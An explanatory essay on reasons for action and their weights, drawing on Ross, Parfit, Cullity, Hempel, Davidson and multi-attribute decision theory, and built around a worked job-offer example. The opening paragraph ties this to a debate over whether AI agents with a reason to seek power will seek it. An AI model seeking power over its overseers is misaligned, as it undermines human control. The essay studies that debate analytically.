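# Having a reason to act and acting on it: the weight of reasons and the prediction of behaviour

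## What it is to have a reason, and for a reason to be decisive

A reason for action is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. A forecast of rain is a reason to call off a picnic, and a promise to visit one's mother is a reason to visit her. People consider reasons both to decide what to do and to predict what others will do. The second use is much less reliable, because an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Other reasons may outweigh it, another option may be better, or the agent may fail to do what it judges best. Philosophers of action, decision theorists, game theorists and psychologists each study part of this gap between having a reason and acting on it. The gap has also come to matter in a dispute over whether AI agents that have a reason to seek power will seek it.

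### A job offer

A firm in another city offers Ana a job. She can take it or stay where she is. Four considerations bear on the choice, and each has a number that represents how much it counts relative to staying.

| Consideration | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | +6 | +6 |
| More interesting work | +2 | +2 |
| Cost of moving | −1 | −1 |
| Living far from her parents | −5 | −8 |
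| Balance | +2 | −1 |

The offer beats staying by 2 in the first case and falls short by 1 in the second. Pay is the same reason in both cases, with the same weight of +6. Someone who knew only about the pay could not tell which case was Ana's.

Each number stands for the weight of a reason, which is how much it counts when the options are compared. In *Weighing Reasons*, Cullity begins from what he calls the Simple Picture, on which a reason is a fact that supports or opposes an action to some degree, and the degrees add up. On this picture, each of Ana's four considerations is a pro tanto reason (Latin for "to that extent"), which means it has some weight but other reasons may outweigh it.

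Cullity takes two further definitions from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A person has sufficient reasons for an option when their reasons support no other option more strongly, and decisive reasons when their reasons support it more strongly than every alternative. Ana therefore has decisive reasons to go in the first case and decisive reasons to stay in the second. Without the interesting work, the sum in the first case would be 6 − 1 − 5 = 0, and she would have sufficient reasons both to go and to stay, but decisive reasons for neither.

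That small change also shows that decisiveness belongs, strictly, to the reasons for an option taken together. In the first case, pay is the heaviest reason, but by itself it only equals the costs. Kearns and Star, in *Weighing Explanations*, describe a case in which every reason for acting is light. Jake comes across a stranger who is somewhat unwell, beside an unlocked Mercedes that Jake may legally borrow. He has always wanted to drive one, and friends are watching. No single one of these reasons would justify driving the stranger to the hospital, but together they do. We can still call a single reason decisive in a looser sense if it would outweigh the reasons against the option by itself, as Ana's pay would at +7.

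Whether Ana has decisive reasons to take the distant job also depends on her other options. Suppose a firm in her own city offers her a post that is 4 points better than staying put. The distant job still beats staying by 2 points, but she no longer has even sufficient reasons to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* compares weighing options this way to a tournament of pairs, in which an option is permissible only if it loses to none of its alternatives.

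### How far the numbers can be trusted

Cullity thinks the Simple Picture needs repairs, some of which are relevant to any attempt to infer a decision from a table like Ana's.

One concerns double counting. If Cullity's wife goes into labour, he has a reason to take her to hospital. That the hospital is a safe place to give birth also seems to be a reason to take her there. But the two should not be added together as separate weights, because the fact that she is in labour gets its weight from the larger fact that the trip is the most convenient way to a safe birth. Similarly, someone who entered both "higher pay" and "she could clear her debts sooner" in Ana's table might be counting one thing twice.

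Some options also can't be compared exactly. In Cullity's example, I may have more reason to eat at one restaurant than at another, yet no more and no less reason to eat at either than to go to a Chopin concert. If my reason to go to the concert were exactly as strong as my reason to eat at each restaurant, I would have equal reason to eat at either restaurant, and I don't. Cullity treats exact comparison as failing only in some cases. I clearly have more reason to go to a once-in-a-lifetime concert than to dinner, and twice as much reason to decline an invitation that would waste two days as one that would waste one. So a table of weights can fairly summarize some choices but be falsely precise about others.

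The most relevant repair here is a proposal Cullity considers, on which the best option becomes what an agent ought to do only when the reasons favour it by a large margin. He imagines a free afternoon on which a bike ride would be more enjoyable than reading poetry in a hammock. He reads anyway, and nothing seems wrong with that. If the proposal is right, Ana may be free to stay, even though her reasons for going lead by 2 and are decisive on Parfit's definition.

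Philosophers have not settled what the weight of a reason is. John Broome compares it to weight on a mechanical balance, where the combined weights on each side explain which way the scale tips. Kearns and Star object that this leaves it "utterly mysterious" what it is for a reason to have a weight at all. They also cite T. M. Scanlon's view that a reason has strength only in relation to other particular reasons. Relative strength is enough for Ana's figures, because they cover one choice between going and staying.

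### Ross's prima facie duties

The pro tanto idea comes from moral philosophy. W. D. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, wanted to explain how a person can be right to break a promise. In his example, a man has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, then finds that he could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. Kant held that the duty to keep promises allows no such exception. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce the most good, which gives the right answer about the accident but, Ross thought, for the wrong reason. In Ross's account, the promise creates one claim on the man and the danger to the victims creates another, and in the circumstances the second is "more of a duty".

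Ross called such claims prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Whether it is a duty proper depends on all the morally significant kinds it belongs to. Ross listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others, but did not claim that the list was complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls prima facie duty the most innovative element of his theory.

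Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie duty", because it does not strictly name a kind of duty and the Latin wrongly suggests an appearance that may vanish on a closer look. He meant an objective fact about the situation. He wrote that when we rightly break a promise to relieve someone's distress, we "do not for a moment cease to recognize" the prima facie duty to keep it. The outweighed duty keeps whatever weight it had. Later writers retain this feature when they speak of pro tanto reasons, and it extends well beyond morality. In Ana's second case, for example, the extra pay is still a reason to go.

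Ross also considered a case in which keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, another act would produce 1,001 units for B, and everything else is equal. He did not find it self-evident that the extra unit releases the promiser, and thought only a much greater disparity would. So the promise counts apart from the good that comes of keeping it. Ana's points likewise measure the weight of reasons, not amounts of benefit. If she had promised her parents to stay nearby, the table would need a separate line for that promise.

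But he did not believe that anyone could calculate the answer. No principle leads from a list of prima facie duties to a verdict on a particular act, and careful study yields at most a "considered opinion (it is never more)". So an agent who weighs the duties conscientiously can still get the balance wrong, and an observer who knows the true balance may then mispredict what the agent does.

### Instrumental reasons

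An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it would help achieve one of the agent's ends. If Ana wants to buy a flat, the pay gives her an instrumental reason to take the job.

Such reasons are easy to have. Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), describes theories on which we have a reason to do something if and only if doing it might help to fulfil one of our present desires. By this test, Ana's wish for a flat gives her a reason to take the job, to borrow from a cousin, to let out her spare room and to bet on horses, though she will do few of these things. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), ties an agent's reasons to the agent's existing motives, and he too says that a person can have reason to do many things that he has "other and stronger reasons not to do".

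Parfit rejected the view that desires provide reasons. He held that a reason to pursue an aim comes from the facts that make the aim worth achieving, and that its weight depends on how worthwhile the aim is, rather than on how strong the desire is, as most desire-based theories hold. This dispute matters for predicting behaviour because it affects how closely we should expect a consideration's weight to match its motivational strength, which is how strongly it in fact moves the agent. If weight simply followed desire, the two would seldom differ much, but if Parfit is right they often will, because people often prefer what is less worth achieving.

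### Three things that "she has a reason" can mean

"Ana has a reason to take the job" can mean that some fact counts in favour of her taking it, that she is aware of that fact, or that the fact moves her. While the offer is still in the post, the pay is already a reason for her to accept, though it plays no part in her thinking. Once she has read the letter, she is aware of the pay but may still not care about money. Philosophers call the pay a motivating reason only if it draws her towards accepting. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves the agent, whether or not it is a good one.

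Logins (2018), in *Subjective Unpossessed Reasons*, quotes a pair of cases from Mark Schroeder. Freddie and Ronnie both like to dance, and there will be dancing at a party, but only Freddie knows this. The dancing is a reason for each of them to go, but in a second sense only Freddie "has" it. Philosophers dispute what this second sense requires; Silva (2020), in *Possessing Reasons*, argues that an awareness more general than knowledge is enough. Broome, in *Giving reasons and given reasons*, objects to the second sense altogether, because "has" in ordinary English marks whose reason it is. If Alex has committed a crime, there is a reason in favour of his going to prison. Many of us would deny that Alex has a reason to go there, however well he knows what he did, because getting him to prison is the courts' job. This matters for forecasting because a fact can favour an outcome without giving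 a particular agent a reason to bring it about.

*Having Reasons* (Schroeder 2007) rejects the Factoring Account, on which an agent has a reason when there is a reason and the agent is aware of it. Williams's best-known example shows a problem for this account. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Yet if the man drinks, we explain his drinking just as we would if the stuff were gin, by what he wanted and what he believed. He acts rationally relative to his false belief, even though no fact counts in favour of what he does.

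Not everyone accepts Williams's verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, objectivists hold that an agent's reasons depend only on the facts, so the man has no reason to drink, while perspectivists hold that his reasonable belief gives him one. Both sides would expect him to drink, but the objectivist usage is more useful for questions about prediction because it distinguishes what favours an act from what will move someone to do it.

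A person can also act without having a reason to. Parfit imagines jumping from a hotel window into a canal because he falsely believes the hotel is on fire. He has no reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he also has a reason not to jump, but it cannot affect what he does.

### From having a reason to acting on it

The inference under examination has one premise:

*The agent has a reason to do X. Therefore it will do X.*

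Part of its appeal comes from how we use the word "reason". Kearns and Star report that Broome distinguishes pro tanto reasons from pro toto reasons, where a pro toto reason is an explanation of why someone ought to do something. For example, the reason why you ought to visit Mr Reed may be that he is the best dentist around. Of the two, only a pro tanto reason can favour an act that you ought not to do. Kearns and Star doubt that the word "reason" has two meanings. But a listener who takes "Ana has a reason to go" to mean "there is an explanation of why Ana ought to go" has already assumed that any opposing reasons are outweighed.

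As it stands the inference is invalid. To reach its conclusion it needs at least four more premises:

1. The agent is aware of the reason.
2. X is available, that is, the agent can do it.
3. No alternative has weightier reasons in its favour.
4. The agent acts in line with its judgement of what is best.

Ronnie is not aware of his reason, and neither is Ana before the post arrives. The agent must also be aware of the competing reasons, and of roughly how much each one counts, or she may misjudge a balance that an observer has got right. If "has a reason" already means that the consideration moves the agent, then the awareness premise is partly built into it. The other premises are not, because Ana's pay can move her and her parents can still move her more.

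People discussing reasons usually take availability for granted. In another version of Jake's story, the stranger needs urgent help and Jake's own car is at home, so whether he drives her to hospital depends on the unlocked Mercedes. Many philosophers would call the Mercedes an enabler, a condition that lets the real reason apply, rather than a reason for driving her.

The premise about alternatives separates Ana's two cases. As worded, it gives the agent only sufficient reasons to do X, which makes X sensible but does not show that the agent will do it. When going and staying tie at 0, Ana can do either without making a mistake. A firm prediction requires decisive reasons, for which decision theory gives the formal criterion. If Cullity's reader in the hammock is not at fault, those reasons probably also have to outweigh the reasons for the alternatives by a comfortable margin.

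Even then, the agent has to act as it judges best. Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, holds that being moved by decisive reasons is part of good deliberation, a standard that actual agents may not meet. Cullity describes a new university teacher who finds the work stressful and on some days feels like resigning. He knows the feeling will pass and that the job will suit him in the long term, but he resigns anyway. This is a clear case of akrasia, which is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best.

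## Why a reason can explain an act afterwards without predicting it beforehand

If Ana takes the job in the other city and a friend asks why, "for the money" can be a good answer. Yet nobody could have predicted the move from the money alone, since in her second case she is offered the same pay rise and stays home. This is odd because, if the pay explains why she went, it seems that someone who knew about it should have been able to predict that she would go.

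In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel defended a theory that implies that thought is right. He held that we explain an event by showing that we should have expected it, given the circumstances and some general laws. He borrows an example from John Dewey, who took glass tumblers out of hot suds, stood them upside down on a plate, and saw soap bubbles grow out from under the rims and then shrink back. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped inside, which expanded and then contracted as the glass cooled. Anyone who knew those facts and the gas laws could have predicted the bubbles. If we explain acts in the same way, a reason that explains Ana's move should, together with the right laws, have let us predict it.

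### Dray's schema and Hempel's

William Dray, a philosopher of history, thought that a historian explains what a general or a king did by reconstructing the agent's calculation and showing that, in the situation as the agent saw it, the act was the thing to do. Such an explanation contains a general statement, but Patten (1973), in *Carl Hempel*, stresses that for Dray this is a normative "principle of action" and not an empirical law. People may or may not do what the principle calls for in their situation.

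Hempel objected that Dray's account shows why an act was appropriate, not why it occurred. If we learn that Ana was in a situation where the thing to do was to accept, we have grounds for believing that it would have been rational for her to accept, but none for believing that she did. Hempel therefore added a premise about the agent and replaced Dray's norm with an empirical generalisation.

| | Dray | Hempel |
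|---|---|---|
| Situation | A was in a situation of type C. | A was in a situation of type C. |
| Agent | (no premise) | A was a rational agent at the time. |
| General statement | In a situation of type C, the thing to do is X. | In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do X. |
| Conclusion | Therefore, A did X. | Therefore, A did X. |

The premise that A was rational adds a fact about A that is missing from Dray's schema. Rationality in this sense is a disposition, and an agent can fall short of it. Hempel mentions people who overlook something they know, forget part of what they want, or make a mistake in reasoning, and he considers such lapses quite likely under time pressure, fatigue or emotional strain. The premise about what any rational agent will do connects the disposition with doing X. Without that premise, we could know that Ana was rational and know everything about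 her situation, but we would still have no statement of how rational people behave in that situation.

*Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) weakens the general premise to "a rational agent in such a situation will *probably* do X". This is easier to believe, but "A did X" no longer follows from the premises, which only make it likely.

Hempel's schema also faces a difficulty he raised against Dray, that a situation may not single out one thing to do. Suppose you may keep one ball drawn blind from either of two urns. The first holds platinum balls, worth 1,000 to you, and lead balls, worth 1. The second holds gold balls, worth 100, and silver balls, worth 10. You don't know the proportions in either urn. A rule that compares the worst outcomes favours the second urn, while a rule that compares the best outcomes favours the first. Hempel thought it very doubtful that any one criterion of rationality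 could settle such cases. If rational agents may choose either urn, then "any rational agent will do X" is false whichever choice we put in for X. The same is true for Ana when her reasons tie.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), argues that reasons explain acts by causing them. His opponents, including Dray, held that the link between a reason and an act is logical or normative instead. Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, argues that Davidson took an important insight about explanation from Hempel but lumped together opponents who disagreed sharply with one another. Davidson disagreed with Hempel about prediction, however.

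Davidson uses "reason" to mean a pair of mental states: a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind, and a belief that the act in question is of that kind. The pay in a job offer therefore gives Ana a reason, in his sense, only once she wants the money and believes that the job would bring it.

1. A person can have a reason for an act, perform the act, and not have acted for that reason.
2. What we later call "the reason" was often, at the time, one consideration among many.
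3. The practical syllogism, which derives the desirability of an act from an attitude and a belief, displays one reason and does not weigh several.
4. A theory that predicts acts from reasons must therefore measure the relative force of the agent's desires and beliefs.
5. So nobody can sharpen generalisations that link single reasons to acts into laws that support accurate predictions.

Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without acting for that reason. A man may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, yet exercise only because his doctor has frightened him about his heart. For Davidson, the wish to lose weight is not the reason he exercised because it did not cause him to exercise. Even the agent can be wrong about which reason moved him. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about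 which motive led to the poisoning. So even if we know what an agent did and every reason she had, we may not know which of those reasons she acted on.

To explain an act, a reason has to cause it in the right way. In a later essay, Davidson imagines a man who wants to break a pot and stamps on the floor, hoping to shake it to pieces. The pot survives, but a bystander swears at the noise, and the man swings round in anger and knocks the pot over. His wish to break the pot caused him to break it, yet he broke it by accident. Davidson doubted that anyone could say what the right way is without an account of how people decide between conflicting desires. He thought the same obstacle stands in the way of serious laws connecting reasons with acts.

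The second premise is about hindsight. Before Ana decides, the pay and her parents are both on her mind. If she goes, we say she went for the money, and if she stays, we say she stayed for her parents. We can wait for her to act before we call one of these *the* reason, but a forecaster has to pick one beforehand. Hempel's rules for statistical explanation forbid having an acceptable explanation ready whether or not an event occurs, yet with reasons we often have one ready for either outcome.

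In Davidson's example of a practical syllogism, Ada presses 7, 2, 9 and the cube root button on her calculator. Any act of hers that takes the cube root of 729 is desirable, and pressing those buttons would be such an act, so pressing them is desirable. We can't explain what she does with a parallel "law" that she performs any act she believes will produce a result she wants, because that law is false of Ada and of everyone else. People mostly do nothing about the ends they could achieve. Davidson guessed that the frequency with which people do the things they have some reason to do is "vanishingly small", and invited his audience to compare the number of actual adulteries with the number committed in the heart.

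Suppose 1,000 employees see an advertisement for better-paid work in another city. All of them would like the money, and 20 apply because of it. Wanting the money explains each of those 20 applications. But someone predicting applications beforehand has to start from all 1,000 employees who have that reason, only 2 per cent of whom apply.

The figures also suggest that an explanation need not show that we should have expected the act. "She wanted the money" explains each of the 20 applications well, even though someone who wanted the money was very unlikely to apply. Davidson grants that a reason supplies a "low-grade statistical explanation", because an agent without any suitable reason could not have performed the act intentionally. But explanations by reasons are good because they name a cause, and he does not think the statistical connection accounts for how good they are.

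We can often name a cause without knowing a law that would have let us predict its effect. Davidson is certain that a window broke because a rock struck it, though he knows no law that says which blows will break which windows. "Fragile things tend to break when struck hard enough" is only evidence that some law covers the case. It is not a rough version of that law, which would be quantitative and use quite different concepts. He thinks generalisations about wanting and doing are also only evidence that such laws exist.

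The final step follows only in part from the premises before it. They support the claim that a generalisation about one reason, taken by itself, will not reliably predict what people do. They do not show that no theory of reasons could, because a theory might measure all of an agent's reasons together, as the fourth premise requires. Davidson needed a further argument for the stronger claim. In the 1970s he argued that we can't credit someone with beliefs and desires at all unless we find her largely consistent and rational, and that no such requirement governs the concepts of physics. He concluded that strict laws will never link the psychological to the physical. Even if he is right, statistical regularities remain, and he allowed for those.

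### Putting every reason into the situation

Hempel can answer the complaint about single reasons, because nothing in his schema limits C to one reason. A full description of Ana's situation would include all her aims, her beliefs about how to achieve them, and any norms she accepts. Hempel also has a principle that calls for this, which is that we must use the narrowest class of cases to which our information assigns an individual. Suppose a patient, Jones, recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. We may not explain his recovery by the high recovery rate for such patients if we also know that his strain resists penicillin, or that he is in his eighties with a weak heart. By the same standard, a forecaster who knows about Ana's parents may not predict what she will do from the pay alone.

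This reply works against the final step as worded, because a generalisation about whole situations is not a generalisation about single reasons. But the strength of each reason still has to be measured. We could not tell Ana's two cases apart from a list of her reasons alone, so C must also include how much each reason counts with her.

The forecaster must also know beforehand that Ana will be rational. Davidson illustrated the problem with Dora, who has a passing fancy for a ride on the fun wheel. We could explain her taking the ride by saying that anyone who is rational with respect to certain beliefs and desires will act on them, and that Dora was rational with respect to hers. Davidson doubted that anything except the ride itself would show that she was rational in this sense. Hempel had answered that the assumption of rationality has some content, because people sometimes fail to act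 on their reasons. Davidson agreed that they fail, but objected that nobody can state, in terms we could check, when they will. If we get evidence of a person's rationality only when they act, the premise that they are rational can complete an explanation of the act but can't be used to predict it.

Adding to C also makes the "law" less general, because fewer people fit it, until it is about one person. Davidson accepted this. If President Ford compromised on an energy bill to curry favour with the voters, we learn a lot about Ford from that explanation and almost nothing about people generally. While the desire lasts, we can expect Ford to be drawn to other measures he thinks voters will like, but we would again need to know what else he wanted before we could expect him to adopt any particular one.

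### Measuring the force of reasons

Decision theory is supposed to provide the measurements. A person's choice depends on how much she values the possible outcomes and how likely she thinks they are, but an observer sees only the choice. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey found a way to separate these two influences. Suppose an experimenter offers her two gambles. In the first, she gets $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't. The second reverses the outcomes. If she has no preference between the gambles, she must think rain as likely as not. The experimenter can then use bets on rain to measure how much she values other things, and use those values to measure how likely she thinks other events are. The theory predicts that she will choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes to her, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

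Davidson thought this was a long step towards a scientific theory of behaviour, and he spent about three years testing it, partly with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel. Once the experimenters defined "prefers" clearly in terms of behaviour, the theory became "eminently testable, and palpably false". They settled for a reading of "prefers" on which the theory seemed roughly right, but only for choices within a narrow range of options.

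A later experiment by Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith found that merely making choices changed subjects' later choices. Subjects made every possible pairwise choice within a small set of complex options, then repeated this in several further sessions. The experimenters withheld all payoffs until the end so that nobody could learn from the results. At first some subjects chose in circles, taking *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. The circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions every subject was close to perfectly consistent. For this reason, Davidson concluded that a theory that measures someone's values at one moment and predicts their choices at another could not yield accurate predictions, even under careful control.

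He also found, unexpectedly, that almost no inconsistencies were left when he pooled all of a subject's choices and counted the option picked more often in each pair as the one really preferred. So the subjects seem to have had fairly stable values from the start, though their early choices expressed them imperfectly. This allows rough predictions, but not exact ones.

Davidson also reports an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which most subjects preferred a certain $400 to an even chance of $1,000. Most also preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1,000 to a one-in-five chance of $400. If getting nothing has a value of zero, the first preference implies that $400 is worth more than half as much as $1,000, and the second implies that it is worth less than half, so the theory appears to be false. Tversky pointed out that getting nothing after turning down a certain $400 may be worse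 than simply getting nothing, and describing the outcome that way removes the contradiction. We pick out "the reason" for an act in a similar way, once the person has acted. An observer can make the theory fit by redescribing the outcomes after seeing the choice, but to predict the choice he has to fix the descriptions first.

Davidson observes that decision theory, even where its measurements work, does not explain why someone prefers one basic outcome to another. Ana has a reason to prefer living in the new city and another reason to prefer living near her parents, and we cannot use the theory to predict which of these reasons will prevail. It takes her preference between the outcomes as given and predicts what she will choose when they come with risks attached. The reply does show that the relative force of reasons can be measured. The fourth premise therefore stands, as a demand that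 decision theory can partly meet. The third premise also stands, since the theory predicts from a whole pattern of preferences and never from a single reason.

### Laws that hold other things being equal

A more modest reply does not depend on accurate laws. Many useful generalisations describe what happens unless something interferes, without listing everything that might. "People who can earn more by moving will move, other things being equal" may be one of them, and it may support a prediction about what Ana will probably do.

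Davidson's example of such a generalisation is that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will, if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. He called this a truism and contrasted it with the law for how fast a body falls in a vacuum. We can find out in advance whether we have a vacuum, and we know what allowance to make if we don't, but we have no comparable test for an overriding desire. If "other things being equal" only means "unless another reason outweighs it", the generalisation about pay is true of Ana whether she goes or stays.

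A reason can sometimes support a prediction, because we can sometimes check beforehand whether anything outweighs it. Suppose an employee can have the same job, in the same building, at higher pay, and we have looked for drawbacks and found none. The prediction that he will take the higher pay is then a good one, but it rests as much on what we found out about the drawbacks as on the pay.

We may also know roughly how often other things are equal, even if we can't tell whether they are in a given case. Davidson compares predicting behaviour to predicting the weather, where the descriptions that interest us, such as "a cool, cloudy day with rain in the afternoon", have little to do with the concepts in the precise laws. The comparison is fair, but forecasters still give useful odds of rain. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, a recent look back at Dray, makes the related point that using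 generalisations in a historical explanation does not commit anyone to Hempel's model. Davidson never denied that we have looser laws about people, including some about how long desires tend to last and what changes them.

So the final step of his argument holds for accurate laws about single reasons, but it does not rule out probabilistic predictions. The odds in such a prediction usually come from a record of what Ana, or people in her position, did before. Someone who knew only that the higher pay was a reason for her to go would have no basis for estimating them.

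## Reasons and weights in decision theory

If we knew how much each of Ana's reasons counts with her, we could also use them to estimate the odds that she will move. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options that differ in several ways, have a standard formula for adding up reasons. We can use it to state exactly how having a reason differs from having decisive reasons.

### The additive formula

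Suppose that n attributes matter to an agent, such as pay and distance from family. Option a has a score on each attribute, s₁(a), s₂(a) and so on, and each attribute has a positive weight, w₁, w₂ and so on. The value of the option is the sum of weight times score:

V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

*Preference Programming* presents the model in this form, with scores between 0 and 1 and weights that sum to 1. To compare a with another option b, we subtract:

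V(a) − V(b) = w₁[s₁(a) − s₁(b)] + … + wₙ[sₙ(a) − sₙ(b)]

Each term on the right is the contribution of one attribute. There is a reason for a over b if at least one term is positive. The reasons for a are decisive if the sum is positive whichever alternative takes the place of b.

In Ana's case, moving scores 1 on pay and on interesting work, and 0 on avoiding the cost of a move and on living near her parents. Staying has the opposite scores. Pay has a weight of 6, interesting work 2, avoiding the cost of a move 1, and living near her parents d. The difference between moving and staying is 6 + 2 − 1 − d, or 7 − d, so Ana moves only if d is less than 7. In her first case d is 5, so she moves, and in her second it is 8, so she stays. She has a reason to move in both cases, because the pay term is +6 whatever the value of d, but her reasons to move are decisive only in the first.

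Weights like these are easy to misread. To make them sum to 1, we divide each by their total, which is 14 in the first case and 17 in the second. Pay's share then falls from 0.43 to 0.35, although nothing about the pay has changed. The weight of 6 also applies only to this particular raise. Even if Ana says money matters less to her than family, we don't know how she would respond to a raise ten times as large.

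### When the existence of a reason is enough

We can tell that a is better than b without knowing the weights if no term in the difference is negative and at least one is positive. The sum is then positive, so a is better. Changing the weights changes the size of the terms but not their signs, as long as the weights stay positive, so the result holds whatever the weights are. In decision theory, a is said to dominate b when it is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. For example, if an employee can have the same job in the same building at higher pay, that option dominates staying at the current pay.

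If a is worse than b on even one attribute, we can raise the weight of that attribute, keeping the other weights fixed, until b wins. So someone who knows which reasons favour each option, but not their weights, can be sure which option wins only if one dominates. This is why it makes sense to look for dominance first. The UK's Government Analysis Function, in *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, puts the check for dominance before analysts ask people about their preferences.

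An act rarely dominates doing nothing, because almost everything we do takes time, money or effort, and doing nothing usually saves some of it. If the agent cares about that saving at all, doing nothing scores better on one attribute, so the act does not dominate. Dominance is unlikely even if we ignore this. Suppose each attribute is equally likely to favour either option, independently of the others. The chance that a dominates b is then 1 in 16 with four attributes and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. It is lower still when options that do better on one attribute tend to do worse on another, as when better-paid jobs have longer hours.

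An observer may know more than the signs of the terms but less than the exact weights. *Surrogate Weight Research*, a survey of methods for supplying the missing weights, reports that people often struggle to put exact figures on their trade-offs. Some of the methods start from a ranking of the attributes. In Ana's first case, a ranking is enough. Pay counts for more than her parents, and interesting work counts for more than the cost of moving, so each reason to stay is lighter than a different reason to go. In her second case, the ranking is parents, pay, work and moving cost, which is not enough to predict her choice. She stays by 1 if the weights are 8, 6, 2 and 1, but goes by 1 if they are 8, 6, 4 and 1.

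### Adding probability

So far Ana has known what she would get. Suppose instead that moving is worth +2 if the new firm survives and −6 if it fails, while staying is worth 0. If she puts the probability of survival at p, the expected value of moving is 2p − 6(1 − p), or 8p − 6, which is positive only if p is above 75 per cent. In general, an option that gains G or loses L is worth taking only if the probability of the gain is more than L/(G + L). The chance of a better job is a reason for Ana to move whether p is 70 or 80 per cent, but she moves only at 80 per cent.

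To predict Ana's choice, we need the probability that she herself assigns. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) treats practical rationality as responding correctly to one's beliefs about reasons. An unnoticed hole in the firm's accounts is a reason for Ana to stay, but it doesn't lower her estimate. An auditor who finds the hole should think that she has more reason to stay but still predict that she will go.

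We can also measure how much a piece of news counts. Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, builds a formal model of reasons and their weights, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sets out its central formula. We take the difference in value between A and B in each possible state of the world and average these differences by probability:

EV(A vs B) = Σ Pr(s)[V(A in s) − V(B in s)]

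The weight of a fact R, as a reason for A rather than B, is the amount by which this average rises when we suppose that R is true. Suppose Ana thinks the firm has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, and would put the chance at 85 per cent if she learned that it had won a long contract. The contract raises the average from −0.4 to 0.8, so its weight is 1.2, and she moves when she hears the news. If the contract had instead raised her estimate from 50 to 65 per cent, its weight would still be 1.2, but the average would rise only from −2 to −0.8, and she would stay.

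The formula compares two options because a simpler measure, how much a supposition raises the expected value of a single option, can count irrelevant facts as reasons. Schwarz's example is a person deciding whether to get a coffee. Getting a coffee is a better outcome if the person has also won the lottery, so supposing a win raises the expected value of getting a coffee. But a lottery win is not a reason to get a coffee. It adds the same amount to the expected value of not getting one, so the difference between the two options stays the same.

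### How a reason loses weight

The same amount of money usually matters less to someone who already has more. A common model has the value of an income grow with its logarithm. Suppose the 6 points in Ana's table stand for a rise from $30,000 to $40,000. On this model, a rise from $60,000 to $70,000 is worth only 3.2 points to her. She still has a reason to take the extra $10,000, but if the other figures from her first case are unchanged, she now stays.

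Risk has a similar effect. Suppose Ana earns $30,000 and the new firm pays by results, with an even chance of $20,000 or $60,000. The average is still $40,000, but the possible $10,000 loss offsets much of the value of the possible $30,000 gain.

| Present pay | Pay in the new job | Weight of the pay | Balance for moving, first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $40,000 for certain | +6 | +2 |
| $60,000 | $70,000 for certain | +3.2 | −0.8 |
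| $30,000 | Even chance of $20,000 or $60,000 | +3 | −1 |

In all three rows, the new job pays $10,000 more on average and the pay is a reason to move, but she moves only in the first. Risk weakens this reason, and a large enough risk can turn the pay into a reason against moving. With an even chance of $10,000 or $70,000, the pay as a whole counts against the move by 2.6 points, and only the chance of the higher salary still counts in favour of it.

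In expected utility theory, the values of the outcomes should already include all of an agent's caution. Real agents may be more cautious than that. If Ana counts the firm's failure as twice its 6 points, she needs to be 86 per cent sure that the firm will survive, rather than 75 per cent.

### The best alternative

The formula also shows why a forecaster has to study the alternatives as closely as the act. An option wins by the difference between its value and that of the best alternative, so adding a point to the best alternative has the same effect as taking a point from the option. *Comparativism* (2016) defends the underlying general view that rational choice rests on a comparative fact about the options.

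A raise worth 3 points from Ana's present employer would keep her from moving, as the better post in her own city would, because it would cut her balance for moving from +2 to −1. Improving a weaker alternative makes no difference if it remains worse than staying. An offer 4 points worse than staying, for example, could improve by 3 points without affecting what she does.

The more options an agent has, the more likely one of them is to be better than the act we have in mind. If Ana has ten other options, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being better than the move, the move has only about a 35 per cent chance of being best.

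### Which reasons move the agent

These sums all include every reason that bears on Ana's choice, whether or not she has it in mind. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, include only the reasons that motivate her. They observe that rational choice theory leaves out reasons, while philosophers who write about reasons seldom use its formal models. In the standard theory, an agent's preferences between fully described outcomes never change, and new information can change only her view of which outcomes are likely.

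In Dietrich and List's theory, a reason is a proposition that is true of some options and false of others. At any time, a set of these propositions motivates the agent, and she sees each option only as the combination of motivating reasons that are true of it. A *weighing relation* ranks the possible combinations. She prefers one option to another if and only if the weighing relation ranks the first option's combination higher.

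Their example has two possible reasons for an agent to favour a state of affairs: that health care is available to everyone, and that it is cheap for her. Her weighing relation ranks both together first, then availability alone, then cheapness alone, then neither. She compares care that is available to everyone but expensive for her with care that is cheap for her but not available to everyone. She prefers the first when both reasons motivate her and the second when only cheapness does. Her weighing relation is the same in both cases, and her preference changes because different reasons motivate her.

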